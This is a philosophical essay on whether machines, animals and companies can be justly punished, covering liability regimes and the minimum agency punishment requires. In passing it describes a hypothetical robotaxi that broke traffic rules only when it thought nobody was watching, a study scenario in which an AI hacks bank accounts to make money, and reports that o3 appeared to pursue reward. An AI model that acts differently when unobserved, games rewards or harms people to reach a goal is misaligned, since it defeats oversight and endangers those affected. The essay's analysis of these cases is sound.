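In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of people killed through negligence a right to claim damages. Lord Campbell, who introduced both bills, teased the Lord Chancellor that, under the existing law, a railway company would be very sorry to break his leg, because he could sue, but would not care "one farthing" if it killed him (Hansard, *HL Deb 07 May 1846 vol 86 cc173-5*). In the same debate, Lord Denman called the deodand law barbarous and absurd, but also the only existing security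 against reckless killing, which he saw as a strong argument for the compensation bill. In his view, deodands were useful because they put pressure on people, and a law could do that without treating a train as guilty.

### Whether satisfying victims is enough

Someone might agree that a machine cannot deserve punishment and still want to punish it for the victims' sake. Ungless and colleagues quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that people harmed by a robot may not be able to choose to get satisfaction from anything but the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, fining Tesber's makers might leave the family with a grievance that crushing the taxi would relieve. Ungless and colleagues use the term "satisfaction gap" for the possible difference between what the public wants and what the law provides.

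There is some evidence against this argument. Eng and Yam's results suggest that punishing machines is not very good at making people feel that justice has been done. Compensation may also satisfy victims more than the argument implies. *Why we don't always punish* reports experiments in which one player divided a dollar with another, sometimes keeping 90 cents. Victims of an unfair split who received full compensation showed no increased desire to punish, even when punishing was free. This is a reason not to assume that victims always want punishment most, though it doesn't show that money would console a bereaved family, whose loss nobody can fully make good.

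Suppose the company invites the family to a scrapyard, where they watch a crusher flatten a white taxi and go home relieved. A week later they learn that it was an identical taxi with a blank computer, and that the one that killed their relative is still carrying passengers. They would probably feel cheated, partly because the dangerous taxi is still on the road. But if they would still feel cheated after the company took it out of service, they presumably wanted something to happen to the taxi that did it.

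That wish may depend on believing that being crushed is bad for the taxi. If the belief is false, the court would be comforting the family by encouraging a mistake. The family may instead know that the taxi feels and loses nothing, and still want to see it destroyed, as a widow might want to burn the car in which her husband died. That wish is not irrational, and a court could allow it, but destroying the taxi would then be a ceremony for the family rather than a punishment.

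If the taxi does have a stake in what happens to it, the court would be harming it to make someone else feel better. This is no more just than jailing a shoplifter's brother because the shopkeeper would enjoy it. The victims' satisfaction can be a reason to punish someone only if that person deserves it.

A related argument is that punishing a machine affirms the norm it broke. *Robot Criminals* argues that labelling a robot a criminal can censure wrongdoing and ease victims' emotional harm, provided that the robot can make moral decisions, act on its reasons and communicate them. This condition excludes calculators, chess engines and probably Tesber. The argument is much stronger for a robot that meets the condition, since there is at least something to censure.

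In Tesber's case, a court could affirm the norm without penalizing the taxi, by declaring publicly that running the man over was wrong and that nobody may put such a taxi on the road. The same difficulty applies to Cogley's hope, in The Gradient, that punishing a robot could show the enemy that their lives counted. The enemy might reasonably be more impressed if the army stopped using the robot and answered for sending it.

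### Who escapes when the machine takes the blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's story of the bombed soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Half the versions had a human pilot and half had an AI pilot. On average, participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. They blamed the commander more for sending an AI than for sending a human, but less than they blamed a human pilot for dropping the bomb. The average responsibility they assigned to the pilot and commander together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or an AI.

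So participants still held the commander responsible when a machine was used, but they assigned part of the responsibility to the machine, which no existing court can hold to account. *Robot Criminals* points out that convicting a robot would not legally absolve its makers or owners. But a jury that thinks the robot was mostly to blame may be less inclined to look for a negligent engineer.

In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), fifty participants considered a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The user may well deserve less blame because they asked only for money. But participants could not blame the company that built the system, because the story did not mention it.

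Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the machine's share of the blame when the law rules it out. Their jurors first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors began with identical figures:

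| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A assigned the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. Juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would recover $90,000 under juror A's division and only $75,000 under juror C's.

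In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than if the company had taken over the AI's share. That comparison assumes the company should answer for everything its AI does. The figure is 27% if the AI's share is instead divided among the other parties in proportion to the fault they already had. One juror who assigned 65% of the fault to an AI for deleting business data said its company deserved no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

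Companies have a reason to encourage this way of thinking, because it can shift blame away from them. Ungless and colleagues say that Air Canada tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer, but lost the case. The ruling held the airline as responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot as for that of its website.

### What to do with a harmful system instead

When a system can't properly be punished, people can still repair it, withdraw it or hold its makers and users liable. These measures serve different purposes, and a serious case may call for all of them.

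Repair's main advantage is that it can prevent the same harm from happening again. If Tesber's makers give it a strong aversion to hitting people, they can make the same change to every taxi they run, including those that have never hurt anyone. Punishing those taxis would be unfair, but a repair doesn't have to be deserved. Repair also fits the one aim that Lima's participants thought machines could meet, which was learning from their mistakes. It is hard to know whether a repair has worked, though. Tesber broke traffic rules only when it thought nobody was watching, so its makers would have to test it when it had no sign that anyone was.

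Withdrawal makes more sense when nobody understands the fault or can test a repair. It protects people immediately, but they lose the system's benefits. Suppose the taxis, even with the fault, kill three people a year, and human drivers would kill ten on the same journeys. If passengers went back to human drivers for a year, about seven more people would die. The company might do better to keep the taxis out of narrow lanes at night until it finds the fault. Switching a system off may also leave its victims dissatisfied. Ungless and colleagues note that bad feelings can last long after people withdraw a harmful technology.

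Neither measure pays the dead man's family. Liability does, and it gives companies a reason to prevent harm before it happens. Nguyen and colleagues discuss several ways to arrange it:

- **Vicarious liability** would make a company answer for its AI as it answers for an employee. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI agents could not then escape paying for their mistakes by calling the agents autonomous.
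- **Strict product liability** makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Victims don't have to show which engineer was careless, and the manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers. The EU applies this rule to AI products released from 9 December 2026.
- **Joint and several liability** lets a victim collect the full award from any one of the defendants at fault. Nguyen and colleagues favour it for people and companies that use or deploy generative AI without reasonable care, because the victim can then still get paid if one defendant has no money. The drawback is that a company only 1% at fault could have to pay almost everything.

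Users should also be liable when they are careless. If a passenger had disabled Tesber's cameras for a joke, making only the manufacturer pay would give passengers less reason to leave the cameras alone.

Civil liability may still seem too mild if a system does something that would be a serious crime for a human. Abbott and Sarch are concerned about cases in which no identifiable human has committed a crime. Instead of punishing the AI, they propose officially designating a person in advance as responsible for it. This would prevent everyone involved from blaming someone else and give the designated person a strong reason to supervise the system. But if she supervised it as carefully as anyone could and it killed someone anyway, imprisoning her would be unjust for the same reason as punishing the shoplifter's brother. Making her, or the company that appointed her, pay the victim's family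 would be easier to justify.

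## The least agency that just punishment requires

Most people would call it unjust to imprison someone who had supervised a machine as carefully as anyone could. A government that cared only about preventing deaths might disagree if the punishment made other supervisors more careful. They could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the punishment was just, because they have different value systems, or sets of norms and aims.

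A punishment is just relative to a value system if it meets that system's conditions for just punishment. Calling it just in this sense is like calling a tackle legal in rugby. The same tackle might be illegal in football, and rugby might not be a good game. So there may be no single minimum level of agency that just punishment requires, but there can be one for each value system.

### Whose values matter

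The punisher's values determine what counts as an offence, but a penalty is a loss to the target only if it goes against the target's own values, or at least its goals. If the punishment is also meant to make the target see what it did wrong, the target has to understand the punisher's values.

Suppose a monastery forbids guests to talk at dinner and takes away the pudding of anyone who does. One evening a monk takes the puddings of three guests, Ada, Ben and Cara. Ada had talked, but nobody had told her the rule, she can't make sense of the monk's gestures, and she dislikes pudding. Ben had kept silent, badly wanted his pudding, and has no idea why it has gone. Cara had also kept silent and dislikes pudding, but she knows the rule and realises that the monk mistook her for her neighbour. Only Ada broke the rule, only Ben lost anything he cared about, and only Cara understands why the monk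 took her pudding.

Suppose a chess engine repeats a position and has to start its next game without a queen as a penalty. The engine did what it is being penalized for, and losing the queen works against its goal of winning, but it will never know why the queen is gone.

Understanding the punisher's values doesn't require sharing them. A pacifist who refuses to join the army can know exactly why the court convicts her and still think she is right. Robert Nozick thought retributive punishment should link wrongdoers with correct values. Bennett (2002), in *Punishment*, respects this as an ideal but thinks the basic idea of punishment is less ambitious. Even Duff, who wants punishment to persuade offenders to repent, faces the objection that a state should leave them free to remain unpersuaded. If just punishment required shared values, it would exempt the offenders who reject the law most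 firmly.

### What each view requires

Hart separated three questions about punishment: why to have it at all, whom to punish, and how much. The answers can rest on different principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart justified the institution by its benefits but would not allow the state to pursue them by deliberately punishing innocent people. This table gives the least that each aim requires by itself, so someone with a mixed view like his has to combine conditions from more than one row.

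| Aim | What the target needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Goals, and choices that respond to the prospect of a penalty | A threat works only if the target expects the penalty to cost it something it is trying to get or keep |
| Rehabilitation | Lasting change through its own learning | If someone else makes the change directly, it is a repair |
| Retribution | A stake, and an act that is its own | A burden can't be deserved for somebody else's act, and a target with nothing to lose can't bear one |
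| Moral communication | An understanding of reasons | A reproach tells the target why its act was wrong |

The first row applies to deterring the target itself. If the aim is to deter other people, the target doesn't need to meet any condition. Critics object that this would let the state frame an innocent person whenever doing so would prevent enough crime. Some consequentialists, who judge punishment by its results, accept that such a punishment would be justified if it had the best results. Others reply that officials will get the best results if they treat punishing the innocent as simply wrong. The critics answer that the wrongness of punishing the innocent would then still depend on its effects.

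Benn would add an understanding of reasons to the second row's requirements for rehabilitation, because he thinks reform includes remorse. On his view, a program that only learns to avoid low rewards could never be rehabilitated.

The retribution row is the most disputed. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, denies that a machine's acts are its own in the required sense. A machine may choose between actions, but its designers have fixed the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so he compares it to a secretly manipulated person. He allows an exception if the design is abstract enough to leave the machine sufficient freedom. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, replies to a similar worry by comparing designers to parents. Parents do much to shape their children, but adults are normally responsible for their own acts. The comparison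 suits an agent whose developers gave it broad aims and left it to work out the rest, but not a classical chess engine, whose programmers specified the value of every piece.

Some retributivists would require more than the conditions in the table. If offenders deserve punishment because they take an unfair advantage, they must have benefited from other people's restraint. A burglar has benefited, because his neighbours' respect for the law protects his own house. A robot that owns nothing, and for which nothing ever goes better or worse, has gained nothing from anyone's restraint, so punishment would have no advantage to cancel.

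The last row is based on Duff's view that the message is mainly for the offender. If the message is for the community instead, the target only has to be something it makes sense to condemn.

### Whether all the views share a minimum

The rows don't have an entry in common, but the views behind them might still share a minimum requirement. A plausible candidate is that the target has goals the penalty can frustrate, and that a norm, or a penalty attached to it, can make a difference to what the target does. The second condition doesn't require the target to understand the reason for the norm. A driver who slows down for speed cameras but has never wondered why speeding is dangerous meets it.

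Just punishment requires a target with goals because punishing something means intending something bad for it. Suppose a ministry smashes calculators that display false totals, hoping to frighten manufacturers. Officials who know that nothing can be bad for a calculator are only threatening the manufacturers, and officials who believe that calculators mind being smashed are mistaken. Neither group can be punishing a calculator justly, unless a value system allows punishers to be wrong about what they are punishing.

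Even a painful penalty that obstructs none of an offender's plans normally frustrates a goal, because she wants the pain to stop. A creature that felt pain but wanted nothing, not even for the pain to end, would be a stronger challenge to the claim that punishment requires goals, if such a creature could exist. But it could hardly have committed an offence, because it would never have done anything for the sake of a result.

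The requirement that a target can adjust its conduct to a norm has a different basis. Threats can't deter a target whose behaviour they can't influence, and reproach can't guide it. Learning counts as reform only if it brings behaviour closer to the norm. Most retributivists would agree that nobody deserves punishment for breaking a rule they could never have taken into account. The views in the table share this half of the minimum, but a value system can reject it. Draco's law banished statues, and a government can punish people for things that were legal when they did them.

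Incapacitation seems to require no agency, since removing a calculator's battery stops it. But a court that confines a mentally ill killer only to protect people is not punishing him, and someone who switches off a machine only because it is dangerous is not punishing it either.

Once there are grounds for punishing someone, preventing further offences can be a good reason to choose one penalty over another. By itself, prevention justifies restraint, which requires only that the target be dangerous. Duff objects that penal systems built on threats and confinement treat offenders as dangerous outsiders when they should treat them as members of the community who might recommit themselves to its values. This is a serious objection to locking up citizens, but it doesn't apply to a malfunctioning taxi, because nobody is excluding the taxi from a community. Someone who only wants to keep the taxi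 off the road doesn't need to show that it has the minimum agency that just punishment requires.

We can therefore keep the proposed minimum, though meeting it is rarely enough to make punishment just. A young child has goals and can follow rules, but few value systems would allow a court to sentence her.

### The six cases

The next table assumes that the target has broken a rule and that someone with authority wants to punish it. "Yes" means the target meets the condition for that aim, so the punishment could be just under a value system with no other requirements.

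| Target | Deterrence | Rehabilitation | Retribution | Moral communication | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No | It has no goals |
| Classical chess engine | No, as normally built | No | No | No | Its search leaves out both the rule and the penalty |
| Simple learning program | No | It changes, but a low reward is not a punishment | No | No | Nothing suggests that a low reward is unwelcome to it |
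| Language-model agent | Sometimes | Only if the lesson lasts | Unknown | Possibly | Whether it has a stake, and whether reasons move it |
| Dog | Sometimes | Yes, in the sense of learning | Disputed | No | Whether it can judge that an act is wrong |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Whether its losses are more than its members' losses |

A programmer could easily change the chess engine's first "no". Suppose a tournament punishes a repeated position by immediately removing one of the offender's bishops, and the programmer adds this penalty to the rules the engine uses to generate positions. If repeating would otherwise score 0.40 more than the next best move, losing a bishop, worth 3, makes it score 2.60 less. The engine then avoids the repetition because it would lose the bishop.

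This engine has a goal that the penalty can frustrate, and its conduct responds to a norm. If it still repeated a position because its search had missed something, taking its bishop would be just under a value system that requires only deterrence. The penalty would be more like a parking ticket than a prison sentence, since the engine cannot receive condemnation. Few people would worry about treating the engine unfairly, because there is so little reason to think it has anything at stake. Many people don't think deterrence is enough to make punishment just, partly because it is a low standard.

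The simple learning program does worse than this modified engine in one respect. Announcing a new penalty would not affect it, because it responds only to penalties it has already received. A more capable system that had come to pursue reward, as some versions of OpenAI's o3 seem to have done, would belong in the row for language-model agents.

#### An agent that can discuss its offence

List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to assess its choices. And it must control which option it takes. In 2021 he thought that AI systems did not yet meet these conditions, but he saw no reason why electronic hardware should prevent them from doing so.

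Today's language-model agents can often meet the second condition by reading the rule. They also readily produce moral judgements, but it is doubtful whether they respond to them. List borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for agents whom people can challenge with reasons and who can give reasons in return. An agent might converse fluently without being conversable in this sense, if what it said about right and wrong had no effect on what it did.

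A judge could test whether a purchasing bot, like those that had to buy toner, meets the condition for moral communication. She could explain that the certificate exists because uncertified factories poison their workers, then see whether the bot pays the extra $2,400 even when an employee mentions an urgent deadline. If it does so reliably, and also responds to reasons it wasn't trained on, it arguably meets the condition.

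An artificial agent might be responsible for a wrong and still have no stake in what happens to it. List thinks that an entity matters in its own right only if it is conscious or has the potential to be, but he doesn't think that responsibility requires consciousness. On his view, a retributivist might face an agent that was fully responsible for a wrong but could not be given what it deserved. For now, a judge who cares only about deterrence could justify penalising an agent in settings where penalties influence it. A retributivist has a much weaker case, because nobody has shown that any such agent has a stake.

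#### A dog that steals the dinner

A dog eats a roast chicken off the kitchen table. Its owner shouts at it and shuts it in the garden, and from then on it leaves food on the table alone, at least while she is in the room. The dog has a stake because it can suffer, and it also has goals and can learn. Under a value system in which punishment is only meant to change behaviour, shutting the dog out could be just, as long as it was no harsher than necessary. If she waited until the next morning, the dog probably wouldn't connect the garden with the chicken, and the same treatment would only make it miserable.

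Whether the dog deserves punishment is a separate question. List thinks that non-human animals can pursue goals but can't be moral agents, and almost all Western philosophers used to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity*, recent research into animals' social lives has made philosophers more open to the idea that some animals have norms and even morality. The dispute is about both what animals do and what should count as morality.

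*Punishing Moral Animals* (2021) accepts a retributivist framework and concludes that if some animals are moral agents, then some of them will sometimes deserve punishment. It also explores the idea that humans are in the best position to punish them. By the same reasoning, a retributivist who is certain that no animal ever deserves punishment has a reason to deny that animals are moral agents.

Even if dogs are moral agents, this dog may not have done wrong by taking food from the table. The rule against it is the owner's, and the dog may have learned only that taking food makes her angry. A dog might more plausibly do wrong by breaking a rule that dogs themselves seem to follow, such as one against biting too hard in play. Suppose a dog bites too hard, its companion walks off, and it bites more gently the next time. The owner would still need a reason to add a penalty of her own, since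 the companion has already dealt with the bite.

Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues against threshold views, on which a being without enough of certain abilities is not a moral agent at all. Without a threshold, a dog could be a moral agent to a small extent. It might then deserve mild disapproval for a vicious bite, but not anything like a criminal sentence or being put down as retribution. An owner or a court might still have the dog put down to protect people, but would need to defend that as incapacitation.

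#### A company that sinks a ferry

In 1987, the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level. Yet the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster, because it treated only individuals, and not the company itself, as responsible agents. List takes this case from Pettit and uses it to argue that companies can be agents distinct from the people in them.

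Part of the argument is that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Imagine a ferry company whose rules allow a ship to sail if the crew is rested, the doors are secure and the sea is calm. Three managers vote on each point separately:

| | Crew rested? | Doors secure? | Sea calm? | Safe to sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
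| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The managers approve each point by two votes to one, so the company sends out a ship that every manager thinks is unsafe. If it sinks, the managers can be blamed for accepting such a procedure, and any who knew the outcome should have spoken up. But only the company judged the ship safe to sail.

A company can also meet List's conditions for responsibility. It can have an ethics committee and compliance staff who assess its plans, answer criticism and stop projects. It responds to the prospect of fines and can reform itself by changing its procedures. List (2019) concludes in *Group Responsibility* that his view supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law.

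Critics might say that a company can follow a reproach only because its employees can. List answers that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not how it does so. Courtenage gives the employees a larger role. Founders design companies, so he thinks a company would have the same excuse as a machine if free human beings did not make its choices. If he is right, the responsibility of companies is no reason to think that machines can be responsible.

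The harder problem with retribution against a company is whether the company has anything at stake. Suppose a court fines the ferry company £5 million. The company will miss its targets, but only people will feel the loss, including shareholders who bought their shares after the sinking and deckhands who lose their jobs. List accepts that companies are not conscious and matter only because of what they do for others. A retributivist who still thinks the company deserves the fine seems to assume that frustrating its goals is enough. She would then have to accept that the same could be true of an AI agent. If she instead justifies the fine by its effect on the people behind the company, she has to show that those people deserve it.

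Companies and AI agents raise this problem in much the same way. The law can tolerate it for companies because deterrence and compensation are already good reasons to fine them. List recommends a similar approach to AI. Regulators would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or people who legally represent them, were fit to be held responsible, and might also require insurance or other funds to pay for any harm.

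### Whether any punisher can call any punishment just

A tyrant could adopt values by which whistling deserves ten years in prison. Every such sentence would then be just relative to those values, so this kind of justice may seem worthless.

A value system sets the conditions for a just punishment, but whether a particular target meets them is a question of fact. If a tyrant thinks it just to imprison people for whistling, and he imprisons a man who never whistled, he has made a mistake by his own standards. If he tries to deter his calculator from insulting him, he will fail, even if he believes calculators can be deterred.

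Bennett's theory is a good test of this reply because it makes blame depend heavily on the blamer's feelings. He follows P. F. Strawson (the father of the Strawson who gave the Basic Argument) in thinking that blame rests on attitudes such as resentment, and that no further fact about offenders obliges anyone to resent them. But he thinks resentment is plainly inappropriate when an act did you no harm, came from unavoidable ignorance, or was committed by a baby or a seriously mentally ill person. Bennett once saw a man make a similar mistake by losing his temper with a stack of chairs.

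He gives two reasons why such anger is out of place. Resentment is an objection to the attitude that someone's act revealed, such as malice or indifference, and it makes sense only towards someone you could relate to as one adult to another. The chairs and the calculator that displayed 412 have no attitudes to reveal, and nobody could relate to them in that way.

Bennett also thinks his theory limits how harsh a punishment can be. People are normally reluctant to hurt one person for the good of others, and resentment of an offender weakens that reluctance. A minor offence weakens it only a little, so it can justify only a mild penalty, and no offence justifies a penalty harsher than the one that would do the most good. The limit is less secure than he suggests, because it depends on what people resent. A tyrant who hates whistling as much as other people hate assault will feel very little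 reluctance to punish whistlers harshly.

Facts about the target can't rule out the tyrant's sentence on an adult who knew the law and whistled anyway. To condemn the sentence, people have to say that the tyrant's value system is bad, which they can do by appealing to their own values. Relative justice allows this, because calling a punishment just relative to a value system doesn't endorse that system, in the same way that a historian who says slavery was legal in a certain country in 1800 is not defending it.

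Some people who want to abolish punishment go further and argue from relativism that the state should not impose its values on those who may not share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious confusion, because the same people insist on how everyone ought to respond to wrongdoing. A judge who is asked to name the value system she is using need not think that all value systems are equally good. She might believe that one is correct and that the tyrant is wrong.

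The tyrant also opens himself to challenge when he calls his sentence just. Unlike a gunman who says "whistle and I'll shoot," a tyrant who forbids whistling under the criminal law claims that whistling is wrong. His subjects can therefore ask him why, and he owes them a better reason than his dislike of the sound.
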